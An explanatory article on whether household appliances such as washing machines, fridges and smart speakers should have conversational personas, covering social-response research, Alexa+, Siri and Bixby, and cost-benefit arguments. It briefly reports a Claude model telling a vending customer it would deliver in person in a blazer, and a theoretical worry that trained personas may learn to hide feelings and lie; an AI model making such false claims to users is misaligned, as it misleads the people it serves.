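# Should Household Devices and Appliances Have Conversational Personas?

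## What a device persona is and how appliances came to have one

A device persona is a consistent character that a maker gives to a physical product through a name, a voice, a temperament, first-person speech or displayed feelings. Smart speakers made the idea familiar. Makers have since used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to add conversation to refrigerators, washing machines, cars and toys. People who design and study these products disagree about whether a device with a simple function should have a character.

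Suppose someone asks a washing machine, "When should I run the wash?" A plain machine replies: "After 10 p.m., when the cheaper electricity rate starts. A normal cycle takes two hours." A machine with a persona might reply: "Laundry night! Hold off until ten, when power gets cheaper. I'd hate for you to overpay, and you sounded so tired last Tuesday that I'll keep the spin quiet." Both replies give the same hour and the same reason, but the second is livelier, professes a feeling about the user's money and mentions how the user sounded last week. Defenders of personas think these additions make a dull machine pleasant to live with, while critics object that no washing machine can back up such claims. Even a user who enjoys them might wonder what else the machine detected that Tuesday.

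Each addition is an anthropomorphic cue, a single design feature that suggests a human. Anthropomorphism occurs when a user attributes human traits to a thing. Either can occur without the other. People name their cars and apologize to robot vacuums that never speak, so a maker who removes every cue may reduce anthropomorphism but will not eliminate it.

The products in dispute are mostly embedded devices, which are physical products that have a main function, such as washing, heating, driving or playing music, and a conversational system built in by the maker. A toy or a companion robot, which people buy for its character, raises different problems.

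### Understanding, speaking and having a character

Arguments about talking appliances tend to conflate three features that a maker can supply separately: understanding speech, speaking in sentences, and having a character. Understanding speech here means turning an ordinary spoken request into the right action. An elevator that announces each floor speaks without understanding anything. A refrigerator can understand a spoken question and silently show the answer on its screen. A pull-string doll has plenty of character but cannot understand speech.

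Whether a device should listen or speak is a separate question from whether it should have a persona. A cook with wet hands benefits from a machine that recognizes speech, and a blind user benefits from one that speaks, but neither benefit depends on the machine having a personality. Similarly, someone who dislikes having a microphone in the kitchen objects to the device listening, and giving it a blander personality would not address that.

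Cues also come in degrees, and it helps to arrange them on a ladder of five steps.

| Step | Cues | What the user might get on asking about the wash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tones and lights | A green light when the cheap rate begins |
| 1 | Plain spoken status | "Cheap rate starts at 10 p.m." |
| 2 | Free conversation in neutral language | The same fact, then a sensible answer to "What if I need the shirts by nine?" |
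| 3 | A name, a distinctive voice and a temperament | "Wanda here. Patience! Ten o'clock, and not a minute sooner." |
| 4 | Displayed feelings, memory of the user, talk of a relationship | "I've missed our laundry nights. Ten o'clock, same as last week?" |

A full persona begins at step 3, but the boundary below it is blurry. A machine can hardly converse freely without using the word "I", and any synthetic voice suggests a speaker of some age, sex and region, so "neutral" at step 2 is a matter of degree. Real products also mix the steps. Memory is hard to classify. If a machine stores a household's usual cycle and applies it without comment, that is just a saved setting. Memory becomes a cue when the machine brings up what it has stored as an acquaintance would.

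### Why people respond socially to machines

Device personas build on people's tendency to read more understanding into a machine's words than the machine has. This tendency is much older than language models and is now known as the ELIZA effect, after a program that held typed conversations. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing the user's own statements as questions. When a user mentioned that her boyfriend had sent her, the program repeated the remark as a question. Many users credited the program with understanding and concern, and explaining its limits to them did not reliably change their minds. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, illustrated the effect with an example closer to a household appliance, a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction.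 A naive customer might take this for gratitude, although the machine is only displaying a stored string.

Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users were deceived, but others who have studied them are less sure. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many people avoided questions that would confuse the program because they wanted to keep the illusion going, and the media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin has argued that long sessions usually turn into play. If the owner of a wisecracking speaker is also knowingly playing along, the charge of deception is weaker, though playing along every day for years may still shape how a person treats the machine.

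In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues developed a research program called "computers are social actors". They proposed that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, meaning out of habit and without reflection, even while agreeing that a computer has no feelings or intentions. A talking washing machine has all three features that can trigger this habit: it produces words, responds to what the user does, and does a job that people used to do.

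Their experiments took a known finding about how people treat one another and put a computer in one person's place. In a 1997 study, participants rated a computer tutor with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and one with a male voice as better on technical subjects. In another study from the same year, people did more work for a computer that had earlier helped them. A label alone also influenced viewers, who thought better of news segments on a television marked "News Television" than of identical segments on one marked "News and Entertainment Television".

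These machines had very little persona. They had no life story or moods, and some had no voice. If people responded socially to them anyway, then even a minimal persona is enough to start that response, and a name or a show of worry only adds to it. Experiments are needed to determine how much it adds.

Later work has qualified the theory. When researchers repeated early experiments about thirty years on, participants no longer treated desktop computers in the same social way. Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan argued in 2020 that people now develop habits specific to machines, where they once applied the habits they use with each other. A 1997 result about desktop computers is therefore weak evidence for or against people responding socially to a speaker that converses freely in 2026.

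Experiments on cues often report a standardized effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

### What makers sell

Samsung made its appliances conversational without giving them much character. In August 2024, it announced an upgrade of its voice assistant, Bixby, for five of that year's products: a refrigerator, a combined washer and dryer, a range, a robot vacuum and an air conditioner (Samsung, 2024). Owners could make several requests in one sentence, such as asking the washer about the weather and telling it to start a load and get the living room cleaned. They could also follow up on an earlier answer. After asking the refrigerator when the family dinner was, an owner could add, "Then set the washing machine to finish one hour before that." Owners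 could also ask what an error code meant or why the refrigerator was clicking. Appliances with screens displayed the reply, and the others spoke it.

This is step 2 with a name added. The owner says "Hi Bixby", but the announcement describes no temperament or feelings, and Bixby is the assistant across the whole range, so neither the fridge nor the washer has its own character. By 2024, a mass-market maker was offering to handle something very like the wash question with hardly any persona.

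Amazon has gone further with Alexa+, the version of its Alexa assistant that runs on language models. Amazon's introduction to the product (2025, updated July 2026) compares using it to "engaging with an insightful friend" and calls the assistant "she" throughout. It says the assistant has a record of what customers have bought, listened to and watched, and can remember other facts on request, such as a daughter being vegetarian and a partner avoiding gluten, which it can then consider when suggesting dinner. The service costs $19.99 a month in the United States and is free with a Prime membership. As of the July update, all customers in the United States and Canada could use it, and eight other countries had early access. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reported that Japan joined them on October 29, 2026. Amazon also says there are over 600 million Alexa devices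 worldwide, but that figure gives little indication of how many households have picked a personality.

Alexa users can choose from four styles besides the standard one. Amazon describes Brief as direct and free of small talk, Chill as a laid-back friend, Sweet as the customer's "biggest cheerleader", and Sassy as sarcastic, with occasional censored profanity. Sassy is unavailable when Amazon Kids is on, and it requires extra security checks in the Alexa app. Engadget's *Amazon introduces three personality styles for Alexa+* lists only Brief, Chill and Sweet, so Sassy appears to be a later addition. In Engadget's examples, when asked how it is going, Alexa says "all systems are Zen" in the Chill style and "I'm radiating pure joy" in the Sweet style.

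Under the hood, as Amazon tells it, each style is a combination of settings on five dimensions:

- expressiveness, from concise to verbose
- emotional openness, from reserved to enthusiastic
- formality, from professional to casual
- directness, from diplomatic to blunt
- humor, from subtle wit to overt sarcasm

Brief, for instance, is concise, casual and direct, with minimal humor. Sweet is warm, casual and emotionally expressive. "Personality" combines dimensions that have quite different consequences. Expressiveness here is mostly a matter of length, and a long-winded answer about the weather is at worst a nuisance. Emotional openness is the setting that leads a device to profess joy and takes it to step 4.

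Amazon says the styles change Alexa's tone without changing what the assistant can do, which means the character is separable from the function. A customer can turn off the cheerleading and still have Alexa dim the lights and order groceries. Amazon's claim doesn't cover whether people use the assistant as well, or as much, without the cheerleading. The Brief style removes the small talk but keeps the name, the voice and the memory of the household, so the device stays above step 2.

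Apple's controls change the sound of the assistant's voice. The company announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026, and released it on September 14, according to Apple's newsroom. Apple's product page describes users picking a voice and then adjusting its "expressivity and pace". *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization options* (Mayo, 2026) describes the controls in an August test version as two sliders with five levels each, where expressivity meant the amount of emotion and emphasis in the voice. A device can therefore display feeling without using emotional words, and a transcript would not show it.

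It is unclear whether these sliders have reached the home. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) limited the expressive voices to certain recent iPhones, iPads and Macs and the Vision Pro headset, with no home speaker on the list. Apple's household hub, HomeView, went on sale on November 13 for $299. It has a seven-inch screen, plays music, makes video calls and controls other devices. MacRumors' *Apple HomeView*, a buyer's guide, describes it as running Siri AI on the A18 chip, which Apple first used in the iPhone 16. The iPhone 16 was not on the June list either, so HomeView may well lack the sliders.

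Apple is also selling HomeView differently from Amazon's "insightful friend". Its executives said part of HomeView's appeal is how little people should have to interact with it, according to AppleInsider's *Simplicity and Siri AI are the HomeView's killer features, says Apple* (2026). Siri still has a name and a choice of voices, which puts it at about step 3. But the two companies, which have similar technology, are betting differently on how much company people want from a household device.

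### Low-stakes tasks in shared rooms

The argument for not worrying about device personas rests largely on the idea that household tasks are low-stakes, meaning that a wrong answer does little harm and the user can undo it. For example, running the wash at the wrong hour costs a few cents, and playing the wrong song does no harm.

"Low-stakes" describes a task, but it is easily misapplied to the device, and a buyer can't judge what a device is able to collect from how trivial its tasks are. HomeView can set a kitchen timer, but it has four microphones to hear requests from across a room, and a camera for video calls and for recognizing up to six household members by face. Apple has worked to limit the privacy risks, though another maker might do less. According to MacRumors, an isolated part of the chip handles the camera and microphone feeds so that neither Apple nor the device's own operating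 system can read them, and personal information appears only when the device recognizes a person's face and that person has a recently unlocked iPhone or iPad nearby.

In a shared room, the person talking to a device is often not the one who chose its persona. Amazon's styles apply to a device, so whoever sets the kitchen speaker to Sweet sets it for everyone else who uses it. Guests can ask a HomeView general questions, play music and control the lights without setting anything up.

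The stakes also vary among a single device's tasks. The Samsung refrigerator that reports the time of dinner also offers explanations for a clicking noise, and a wrong one could leave the owner with a repair bill or a freezer full of spoiled food. HomeView sets timers and sends an alert when it hears a smoke alarm. Alexa+ plays songs and buys things. A persona given to such a device applies to all of these tasks unless someone has designed the device to drop it when the subject changes.

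## The case for leaving personas out by default

Critics of device personas prefer to leave the character out, which is simpler than building a device that drops its character whenever the subject turns serious. They would let a washing machine understand speech and answer in sentences, but they would stop at step 2 of the ladder and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go higher. This leads to persona minimization, the design practice of using only the anthropomorphic cues that the task needs.

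On this view, makers should leave personas out of household devices when nobody has shown a good reason either way. Someone can hold it without thinking that personas are terrible.

### An old debate about software agents

The view is older than talking appliances. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated how much people should hand over to software. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, favored "direct manipulation", his term for software in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can undo it. Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, favored agents, programs that learn a person's interests and act on them unasked. She thought the web was already too big and messy for anyone to manage with sliders and buttons.

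Shneiderman also objected to giving software a human character, because "it misleads the designers, it deceives the users" and weakens people's sense of responsibility. Responsibility mattered most to him. If everyone blames the computer for a failure, nobody asks which programmer or operator caused it. He still held this position in 2023. When ChatGPT declined a request with a first-person apology, he proposed a reply stating that OpenAI had designed the program not to respond to such requests, according to a New York Times report by Kashmir Hill that FlowingData excerpts. On the same principle, a washing machine with a stuck door would display a message that the maker locks the door during the spin cycle, instead of saying it is "sorry".

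Although the two disagreed about delegation, they largely agreed about personas. Maes said that most agents had no persona and that the most successful ones were practically invisible.

Some of Shneiderman's evidence is out of date. He cited the failure of chatty bank machines and of Microsoft Bob, a program with a "social interface". But he also counted conversation in ordinary language as a failure and expected speech to remain a niche. Customers have since bought hundreds of millions of smart speakers, so a product's failure in the 1990s is now weak evidence.

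The obvious objection to persona minimization is that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from anthropomorphizing it. People do this even with machines that don't talk. When the company Shark surveyed 8,000 owners of robot vacuums, over half had named theirs, according to *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), though the sample was not representative. Seymour, Zhan and colleagues reviewed 117 papers in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2023) and doubted that design could solve the problem, since people respond to machines this way largely out of habit.

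Adding human-like cues may still make a difference, even if people anthropomorphize devices to some extent whatever the design. A family that calls its vacuum Gary has made up its own joke, and a vacuum without a persona doesn't tell them it missed them.

### A persona suggests abilities and concern that the device lacks

A voice device has few buttons and little to look at, so people work out what it can do largely from what it says and how it says it. Benjamin Cowan, who studies speech interfaces at University College Dublin, argues from this in an article for The Conversation that if a device sounds human, people expect it to understand them as a human would, and then they run into its limits. One of his examples is Google Duplex, which booked appointments by phone and put "hmm" and "uh" into its speech. People make those sounds to show that they are listening or about to speak.

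The argument is that users infer ability from manner, and a persona gives a device the manner of a capable and caring person, which it is not. In *All Too Human*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) accept trust based on what a system can do but object to trust based on a feeling of closeness, which is no guide to accuracy. For example, the machine may have the wrong electricity rate however charming the user finds Wanda.

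Cowan's article predates Alexa+ and relied on the fact that an Amazon Echo of the time could not converse like a person. Devices that run on language models can now come much closer. If a device can hold a real conversation, a conversational manner gives users an accurate impression of that ability, and much of the complaint about ability no longer applies. Some of it still does, because a device remains fluent across subjects even if it is competent in only some of them. A refrigerator that chats sensibly about dinner may still misjudge a clicking compressor.

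Better language models don't resolve the objection that appliances express concern they don't have. Better phrasing doesn't make the washing machine's "I'd hate for you to overpay" any truer. A defender can answer that an insincere line doesn't deceive someone who knows what it is, just as a greeting card's affectionate message doesn't make people think the card is fond of them. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) found in the 22 studies it reviewed the idea that whether a humanlike design is permissible depends partly on whether users knowingly treat it as make-believe. That is a fair answer for users who keep the make-believe in mind when they decide what to trust, but only experiments can show how many do.

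### The maker writes the character and gains from the attachment

Companies employ people to write their assistants' charm. West, Kraut and Chew (2019) give two examples in *I'd Blush If I Could*, a UNESCO report on gender and digital skills. Microsoft's writers gave its assistant Cortana what one of them called "make-believe feelings", along with opinions, dislikes and hopes. Google's designers imagined their assistant as a young woman from Colorado who had a history degree from Northwestern, had won on a children's quiz show and liked kayaking. West and colleagues suggest that such a character becomes as recognizable a part of a company's image as its founder.

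Critics reason that if people behave differently once they grow attached to a character, the company that decides what the character says can influence its customers' behavior. Some of the changes will benefit the company more than the customer. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, cite research in which people who felt close to a voice assistant were reluctant to swap it for an equally capable one. Ferrario and colleagues point out that makers can have a commercial reason to add humanlike design, because it keeps people engaged, while users and institutions bear the harm.

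In September 2010, two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group put five principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) formally published them in *Principles of Robotics*. Under the fourth principle, designers should not build robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group was partly worried that once an owner is attached to a robot toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. A washing machine's manufacturer could similarly program it to express a desire for the company's own detergent.

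Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled that the academics in the group were strikingly unanimous in seeing robots' charisma as the greatest moral hazard, because it let companies and governments manipulate people. Manipulation here means influencing people by exploiting emotion or bias instead of giving reasons.

The principles do allow personas. The group thought it permissible, and sometimes desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, provided that anyone could "lift the curtain" and find out what the robot was. They found this principle the hardest to word, and *Vulnerable users* (2017) questions whether it is correct about the nature of robots and their relationship with people.

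The argument from the maker's gain has a logical weakness because the conflict of interest doesn't come from the persona. Seymour and colleagues describe research on assistants that appear to serve the user while giving priority to the vendor's own services, and a voice with no character can do that too. Even without Wanda, the machine can recommend the maker's detergent. Critics can reply that people recognize a flat recommendation as advertising more easily than a friendly one. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people react, which the maker's motive alone doesn't establish.

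### Guests and children did not choose it

An adult who buys a talking refrigerator and enjoys its jokes has accepted any risk they carry, but not for everyone else in the room. Supporters of leaving personas out by default also argue that the others can't easily opt out, and that some of them, especially children, are less able to discount what a character tells them.

Seymour and colleagues found a similar problem in research on privacy, where bystanders had no effective way to opt out of recording. They also warned about homes where one person controls the device and another has to live with it, as can happen in rented housing or with an abusive partner. Guests can't turn off a device's jokes either, but jokes harm them less than recordings do. The findings concern microphones and control more than character, so they support the argument only by analogy.

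The case is stronger for children, who may live with the device for years. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which young children applied what they learned from humanlike machines to their understanding of how people treat each other.

West and colleagues also argue that one product's default persona shaped what people around the world expected an assistant to be. Apple sold nearly 150 million iPhones with Siri in about 15 months, and Siri sounded like a playful, obedient young woman. The report takes its title from Siri's stock reply to a sexist insult, which Apple later changed. "Hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices," UNESCO's director of gender equality, Saniye Gülser Corat, said in UN News' *Are robots sexist*.

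The UNESCO report is better evidence against one kind of persona than against personas in general. It recommends that companies stop making assistants female by default, and it suggests that an obviously synthetic voice might help children avoid anthropomorphizing them. But it also describes with approval Kai, a genderless banking chatbot with a recognizably machine-like character, which answers a question about love with a joke about infinite loops and steers customers back to their banking.

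One objection to this argument is that households already impose many things on guests without asking their consent, such as a dog, a radio or a cheerful doorbell. Guests don't choose a plain voice either, and a plain voice isn't neutral, since Seymour and colleagues report that listeners often hear a voice designed to be genderless as male or female. The objection seems right about guests, who stay only a short time. It is less convincing about a child who grows up with the speaker, although parents already choose most of what surrounds a child.

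### The task gains too little to justify even a small harm

Someone who finds the other arguments weak may still object on grounds of proportion. A washing machine needs to convey a time, a setting and the occasional fault. If a character adds almost nothing to that, then even a small harm outweighs it. Akbulut and colleagues propose the underlying test: before building in a humanlike feature, developers should ask whether its benefits justify the likelihood and severity of the harm. For one household over one year, a maker should include the persona only if

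B > p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where B is the benefit to the household, each p is the probability that the persona causes a particular harm there, and each h is the size of that harm in the same units as B. Both sides count only what the persona adds to the same machine at step 2. If the plain machine would have leaked the same data, the leak doesn't belong in the sum.

Akbulut and colleagues also supply a list of candidate harms. They catalog 19 humanlike features, from saying "I" to professing loneliness when the user is away, and argue that such features do harm mainly by producing trust and emotional attachment. They name five near-term harms:

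- **Privacy concerns:** a user who feels safe gives away information and cannot take it back.
- **Manipulation and coercion:** a user who depends on the assistant lets it sway beliefs and choices, even if nobody at the company intended that.
- **Overreliance:** a user acts on bad advice about something that matters, such as health or money.
- **Violated expectations:** the assistant fails to behave like the friend it seemed to be, and the user feels let down or betrayed.
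- **False notions of responsibility:** a user feels guilty about neglecting the assistant and spends time or money on needs it doesn't have.

They add three possible harms to society: people might withdraw from one another, hear only their own opinions repeated back, and become less satisfied with their social lives. The authors call these harms hypothetical and accept that they can't guide development on their own. They wrote the list with advanced AI assistants in mind, and parts of it fit appliances poorly, since few people will worry about having neglected a washing machine.

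To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a persona gives the average household $1.00 worth of enjoyment a year. One harm is overdisclosure, which means telling a device more than the task needs and more than the user would approve of if they knew where the information goes.

| Harm (all figures invented) | Added chance per home per year | Cost if it happens | Expected cost per home |
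|---|---|---|---|
| Overdisclosure | 1 in 100 | $20 | $0.20 |
| A purchase the user would otherwise have refused | 1 in 50 | $15 | $0.30 |
| Acting on wrong advice without checking | 1 in 200 | $40 | $0.20 |
| Serious harm to an isolated or vulnerable user | 1 in 100,000 | $60,000 | $0.60 |
| **Total** | | | **$1.30** |

The expected harm is $1.30 per home each year and the benefit is $1.00, so the maker should leave the persona out, however many homes are involved. Across 10 million homes, the persona would do $13 million of harm a year for $10 million of enjoyment. At a chance of 1 in 100,000, about 100 people across those homes would be seriously harmed each year, but a year-long trial in 1,000 homes before launch would almost certainly find no cases.

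The verdict depends most on the benefit. If the persona were worth just over $1.30 a year, a rise of 30%, the verdict would favor including it. The chance of serious harm would have to fall by more than half to have the same effect. Eliminating unwanted purchases would only make the benefit equal to the costs, and eliminating overdisclosure would still leave the costs higher. The chance of serious harm matters second most and is probably the hardest figure to estimate. At 1 in 10,000, that harm alone would cost $6.00 per home, while at 1 in a million it would cost six cents and the verdict would favor including the persona.

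So the argument works only if B is tiny, and B looks tiny mainly when we count the persona's help with the laundry but leave out enjoyment, which is also a benefit. If a household would pay $5 a year, or about ten cents a week, for a livelier machine, the persona passes even if every harm in the table is tripled.

*Relational Appliances* (2026), a study of a refrigerator robot that promotes healthy eating, reports that even extremely short interactions can support persuasion and a sense of relationship, so brief contact does not guarantee a small effect. This persuasion could raise B if it leads someone to eat vegetables, but it could raise the harms if the maker uses it to sell snacks.

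Adding everything up also hides who is harmed. In the example, millions of households each get about two cents' worth of amusement a week, and 100 people lose $60,000 each. Akbulut and colleagues ask whether harms should weigh more than benefits of the same size, and whether the possibility of an especially severe harm should rule a feature out. Anyone who thinks that possibility should rule it out doesn't need to estimate B.

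### Never, not unless justified, or off until the user turns it on

The strictest version of the view rules out personas whatever their benefit. Shneiderman comes closest to it in *On AI Anthropomorphism*, where he writes that machines "are not an 'I' and shouldn't pretend to be human". That would exclude even the first-person pronoun that most devices use at step 2. The four arguments don't establish this version. They would have to show that no persona on any appliance could ever be worth having, which is hard to do for products that nobody has built yet.

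Most of the view's supporters hold a moderate version, in which makers leave the persona out unless they can justify including one. Cowan rejects humanness as a default design goal but accepts it for some healthcare uses, where a social bond is part of the purpose. Akbulut and colleagues want case-by-case decisions, and *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) advises designers to fit the degree of anthropomorphism to the task and context. For the workshop participants in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality* (2026), whether a robot persona was desirable depended on what it was supposed to do.

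Leaving personas out by default fits the research better than banning them does. Ferrario and colleagues concluded that the studies they reviewed support no verdict for or against anthropomorphism as such, and only six of the 22 were empirical. The weak point is enforcement, because unless someone else checks, the company that wants a persona also decides whether it has justified it.

In the mildest version, the maker ships the persona but leaves it off until the user turns it on. People who bother to turn it on show that they expect to get something from it, which makes its benefit less of a guess. This default also respects the user's choice, although guests and children still get whatever that user picked.

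If personas are off by default, the people who turn them on will not be a random sample of users. Akbulut and colleagues note that lonely people are more likely to see machines as humanlike and to seek out virtual companions. If lonely people are also the most eager to turn a persona on, the average risk and the average benefit among its users both rise, and the default protects indifferent users better than vulnerable ones.

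Amazon's optional styles only partly fit this version, because the standard Alexa is already above step 2 before a customer picks Sweet or Sassy.

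## The case for personas, and for deciding product by product

Many people who design talking products think a plain default is a mistake. They argue that users will imagine a character whatever the maker does, that a language model has a manner even when nobody writes one for it, and that customers like characters. They add that speech and a familiar manner help some older and disabled people. Some researchers distrust any general default, plain or lively, and would decide separately for each product.

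### People hear a character anyway

The linguist James Giangola writes in Google Design's *Conversation Design* that "all voices project a persona whether you plan for one or not." He bases this on how people judge one another, citing a 1975 study in which teachers assessed eight fictional students from a piece of written work, a photograph and a recording of speech. The impression from the recording, whether good or bad, outweighed conflicting impressions from the other two. Giangola concludes that designers should choose a character deliberately, even for a simple application.

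Google's *Create a persona*, a guide for developers of voice applications, gives a procedure for following this advice. The developer picks four to six adjectives, invents a character who fits them, describes that character in a paragraph, and then asks colleagues to score candidate voices against the adjectives. The guide's example is a banking application modeled on an ideal bank teller, because customers already know what tellers do. This partly answers Cowan's complaint that a human manner raises false expectations. If a washing machine sounded like an experienced laundry worker, people might ask it about stains but not about unrelated subjects.

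A company can also check a device's replies against a written character, which it can't do with an accidental one. If the description says "practical and straightforward", a tester can flag a reply that flatters or nags.

Supporters of a plain default can accept nearly all of this, but they reply that it confuses the impression a listener forms, which nobody can prevent, with the character a maker writes, which is optional. Planning for a voice to come across as a dull, competent machine is as deliberate as planning Wanda. Giangola objects that voices supposedly designed without a persona score low on "friendly" and "helpful" and high on "boring", though he cites no study for this. It isn't obvious that a washing machine should be interesting. Giangola also tells designers to keep messages short and relevant, which is most of what persona minimization involves.

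A deliberate character is not reliably safer than an accidental one, either. Pradhan and Lazar (2021), in *Hey Google, Do You Have a Personality?*, reviewed how designers invent characters for conversational software and found a lot of guesswork. Microsoft's designers concluded that most of the target users of XiaoIce, a chatbot in China, were young and female, so they wrote it as an 18-year-old girl. In another project, designers gave a healthcare assistant a docile character because they saw it as a "supporter". Pradhan and Lazar ask whether patients want a docile supporter.

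They also note that most of the characters they reviewed had no stated race or region, and suggest that the unstated default may be a white Western woman. This should trouble the minimizers, because even a maker who wants a plain voice has to find out what kind of person listeners imagine when they hear it.

Practitioners have not always agreed that voice interfaces should have a designed character. In 2004 Giangola and two coauthors wrote that every voice interface has a personality, a line that opens Dasgupta's (2018) textbook chapter *Personality*. But Polkosky (2012), in *Reports of Persona's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, wrote that many practitioners considered persona "a dirty word". Some years later, a writer for Discover judged that opponents of personification had lost influence, and noted that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were crafting distinctive identities for their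 assistants. Personas may therefore be popular as much because four large companies chose to build them as because of anything designers learned about users.

### Every language model has a manner

Older voice devices mostly recited lines that someone had written. A language model composes its own replies, so it has a manner even if its maker doesn't write a character for it. *The persona selection model*, a research summary from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that human-like behavior appears to be the default. The company writes that it "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

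*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the full account. During pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. Many documents contain people, and predicting what a person will write next requires some representation of what that person believes and wants. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to refine one character, "the Assistant", who answers the user. The model draws largely on human characters to produce the Assistant, so odd human details can appear in its answers. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

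Marks and colleagues use "persona" for any character a model can simulate, which is broader than the name and temperament a maker gives a device. But their theory suggests that a washing machine at step 2 of the ladder already has a manner. If the appliance maker hasn't examined that manner, it is whatever another company's training produced.

This is a good reason to examine the manner, but it doesn't follow that the maker has to keep it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, showed that developers can turn it down. They first needed a way to measure human-like tone. For any text *s*, they used an older language model, GPT-2, to compare the probability that a person said it with the probability that a thing did:

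T(s) = log [ P("he said" or "she said", followed by s) / P("it said", followed by s) ]

On a measure of human-likeness that scores "Hello!" above zero and a string of computer code below it, language models' replies scored higher than ordinary web text. Cheng and colleagues infer that the human-like tone comes from post-training, which developers control, and not from the web text.

They then retrained a small Llama model from Meta on 500 pairs of answers in which a human or AI judge had preferred the less human-like one. Its tone became measurably less human-like. Its overall score on a standard set of tests rose, but its score on the chat portion fell. People who compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts preferred the retrained model's on 40% and the original's on 36%, a difference small enough to be chance. The tests used written English, so the results don't show how much warmth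 a synthetic voice would add back.

*Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists things to remove, including customer-service phrases, expressions of care for the user and information nobody asked for. In the laundry example, this would remove "I'd hate for you to overpay" but keep the mention of ten o'clock.

Defenders also worry that suppressing displays of feeling could backfire. According to *The persona selection model*, if developers train a warm, personable assistant to deny having emotions, the model may infer that the character is hiding them and is therefore somewhat dishonest in general. This is a theoretical prediction, not an experimental result. It also depends on a mismatch between warmth and denial, which an appliance can avoid by talking only about its task. By the same theory, if developers train an assistant to be eager even with abusive users, the model may infer that the character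 is really frustrated and lying about it. So the argument is at least as strong an objection to Wanda's professions of joy as to a plain machine.

### Customers say they want it

Amazon gives a simpler reason. It calls Alexa's personality "one of the things customers tell us they love most about Alexa". That would count in a persona's favor, but Amazon gives no figures, and people who dislike a chatty speaker are less likely to own one. Customers also evidently differ, since Amazon describes its Brief style as a response to those who asked for shorter, more direct answers.

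Attachment can make an owner more patient, too. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *Should our digital tools have more ‘personality’?* reports that many Roomba owners want their own vacuum repaired and returned, not replaced, and that people more readily forgive mistakes in a device they regard as alive. Defenders can reasonably say that a household is better off fond of its vacuum than angry at it. But the article also says this fondness gives the company leeway on bugs and keeps customers from leaving, so the owner of a faulty vacuum might be better off annoyed.

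The article also reports that Google and Amazon reduced spoken confirmations such as "okay, turning off the lights", because people who want to sleep don't want a reply.

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence about preferences that supports the minimizers. They examined more than 400,000 examples from five collections of paired answers, in which a judge had marked the preferred answer in each pair. People judged four of the collections, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, judged the fifth. Language models wrote the answers in all but one collection. On average, the preferred answers were less human-like in tone, by about 4% in the collection with the largest gap. Greetings showed the opposite pattern, by about 3%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

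These differences are small and come from judgments of single answers, often to questions about code or politics. Someone who wants a crisp answer about code might still enjoy a joke from the kitchen speaker. Participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* were also divided. One wanted human-like text "just to make it not boring", while another called it "uncanny, even infantilizing". A better test would be to sell the same washing machine with and without a character, at the same price, and see which one people buy and which one they are still happy with a year later.

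### Speech helps some people, but character is a separate matter

The accessibility argument is the hardest to dismiss, because a feature that is a small convenience for most households can determine whether a disabled person can use a machine alone. Someone with a tremor, for instance, may find it easier to ask aloud for a cycle than to turn a dial. But a plain machine at step 2 can take that request as well as Wanda can.

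The evidence that character adds anything is thin. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, held focus groups with 30 US technology workers in late 2023. The workers saw benefits for accessibility and productivity in the systems' natural language capabilities, but these benefits come from conversation rather than character. One product manager said his mother relied heavily on her voice assistant and, when the wifi failed, complained that she couldn't have "my machine" answer her questions. Díaz and colleagues read this as a sign of dependence that human-like qualities had fostered, though her complaint was about losing the answers.

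A designer in the same study said her company's research had found little "thirst for humanlikeness" in the system's output, as opposed to users' input. In a kitchen, that would mean people want to talk to the refrigerator in their own words but don't need it to answer like a friend.

A person with a failing memory may well do better with a device that uses the same voice and phrases every day, but a plain device can provide that consistency too. A persona would deserve separate credit if, say, its encouragement led a nervous user to try a machine they would otherwise avoid. That is plausible, and a trial with three versions of one machine could test it. The figures below are invented.

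| Version of the machine | Older users, out of 100, who set the right cycle |
|---|---|
| Buttons and a menu | 55 |
| Plain speech | 80 |
| Speech with a character | 82 |

A maker that compared only the first and last versions could claim that its friendly machine had helped 27 more people, even though speech alone would have helped 25 of them. Companion robots for older people need a different test because their purpose is to provide company.

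### Deciding product by product

Defenders and minimizers of personas both expect their answer to hold for most household products, while researchers who take a context-dependent view expect the right answer to vary with the task, the user and the culture.

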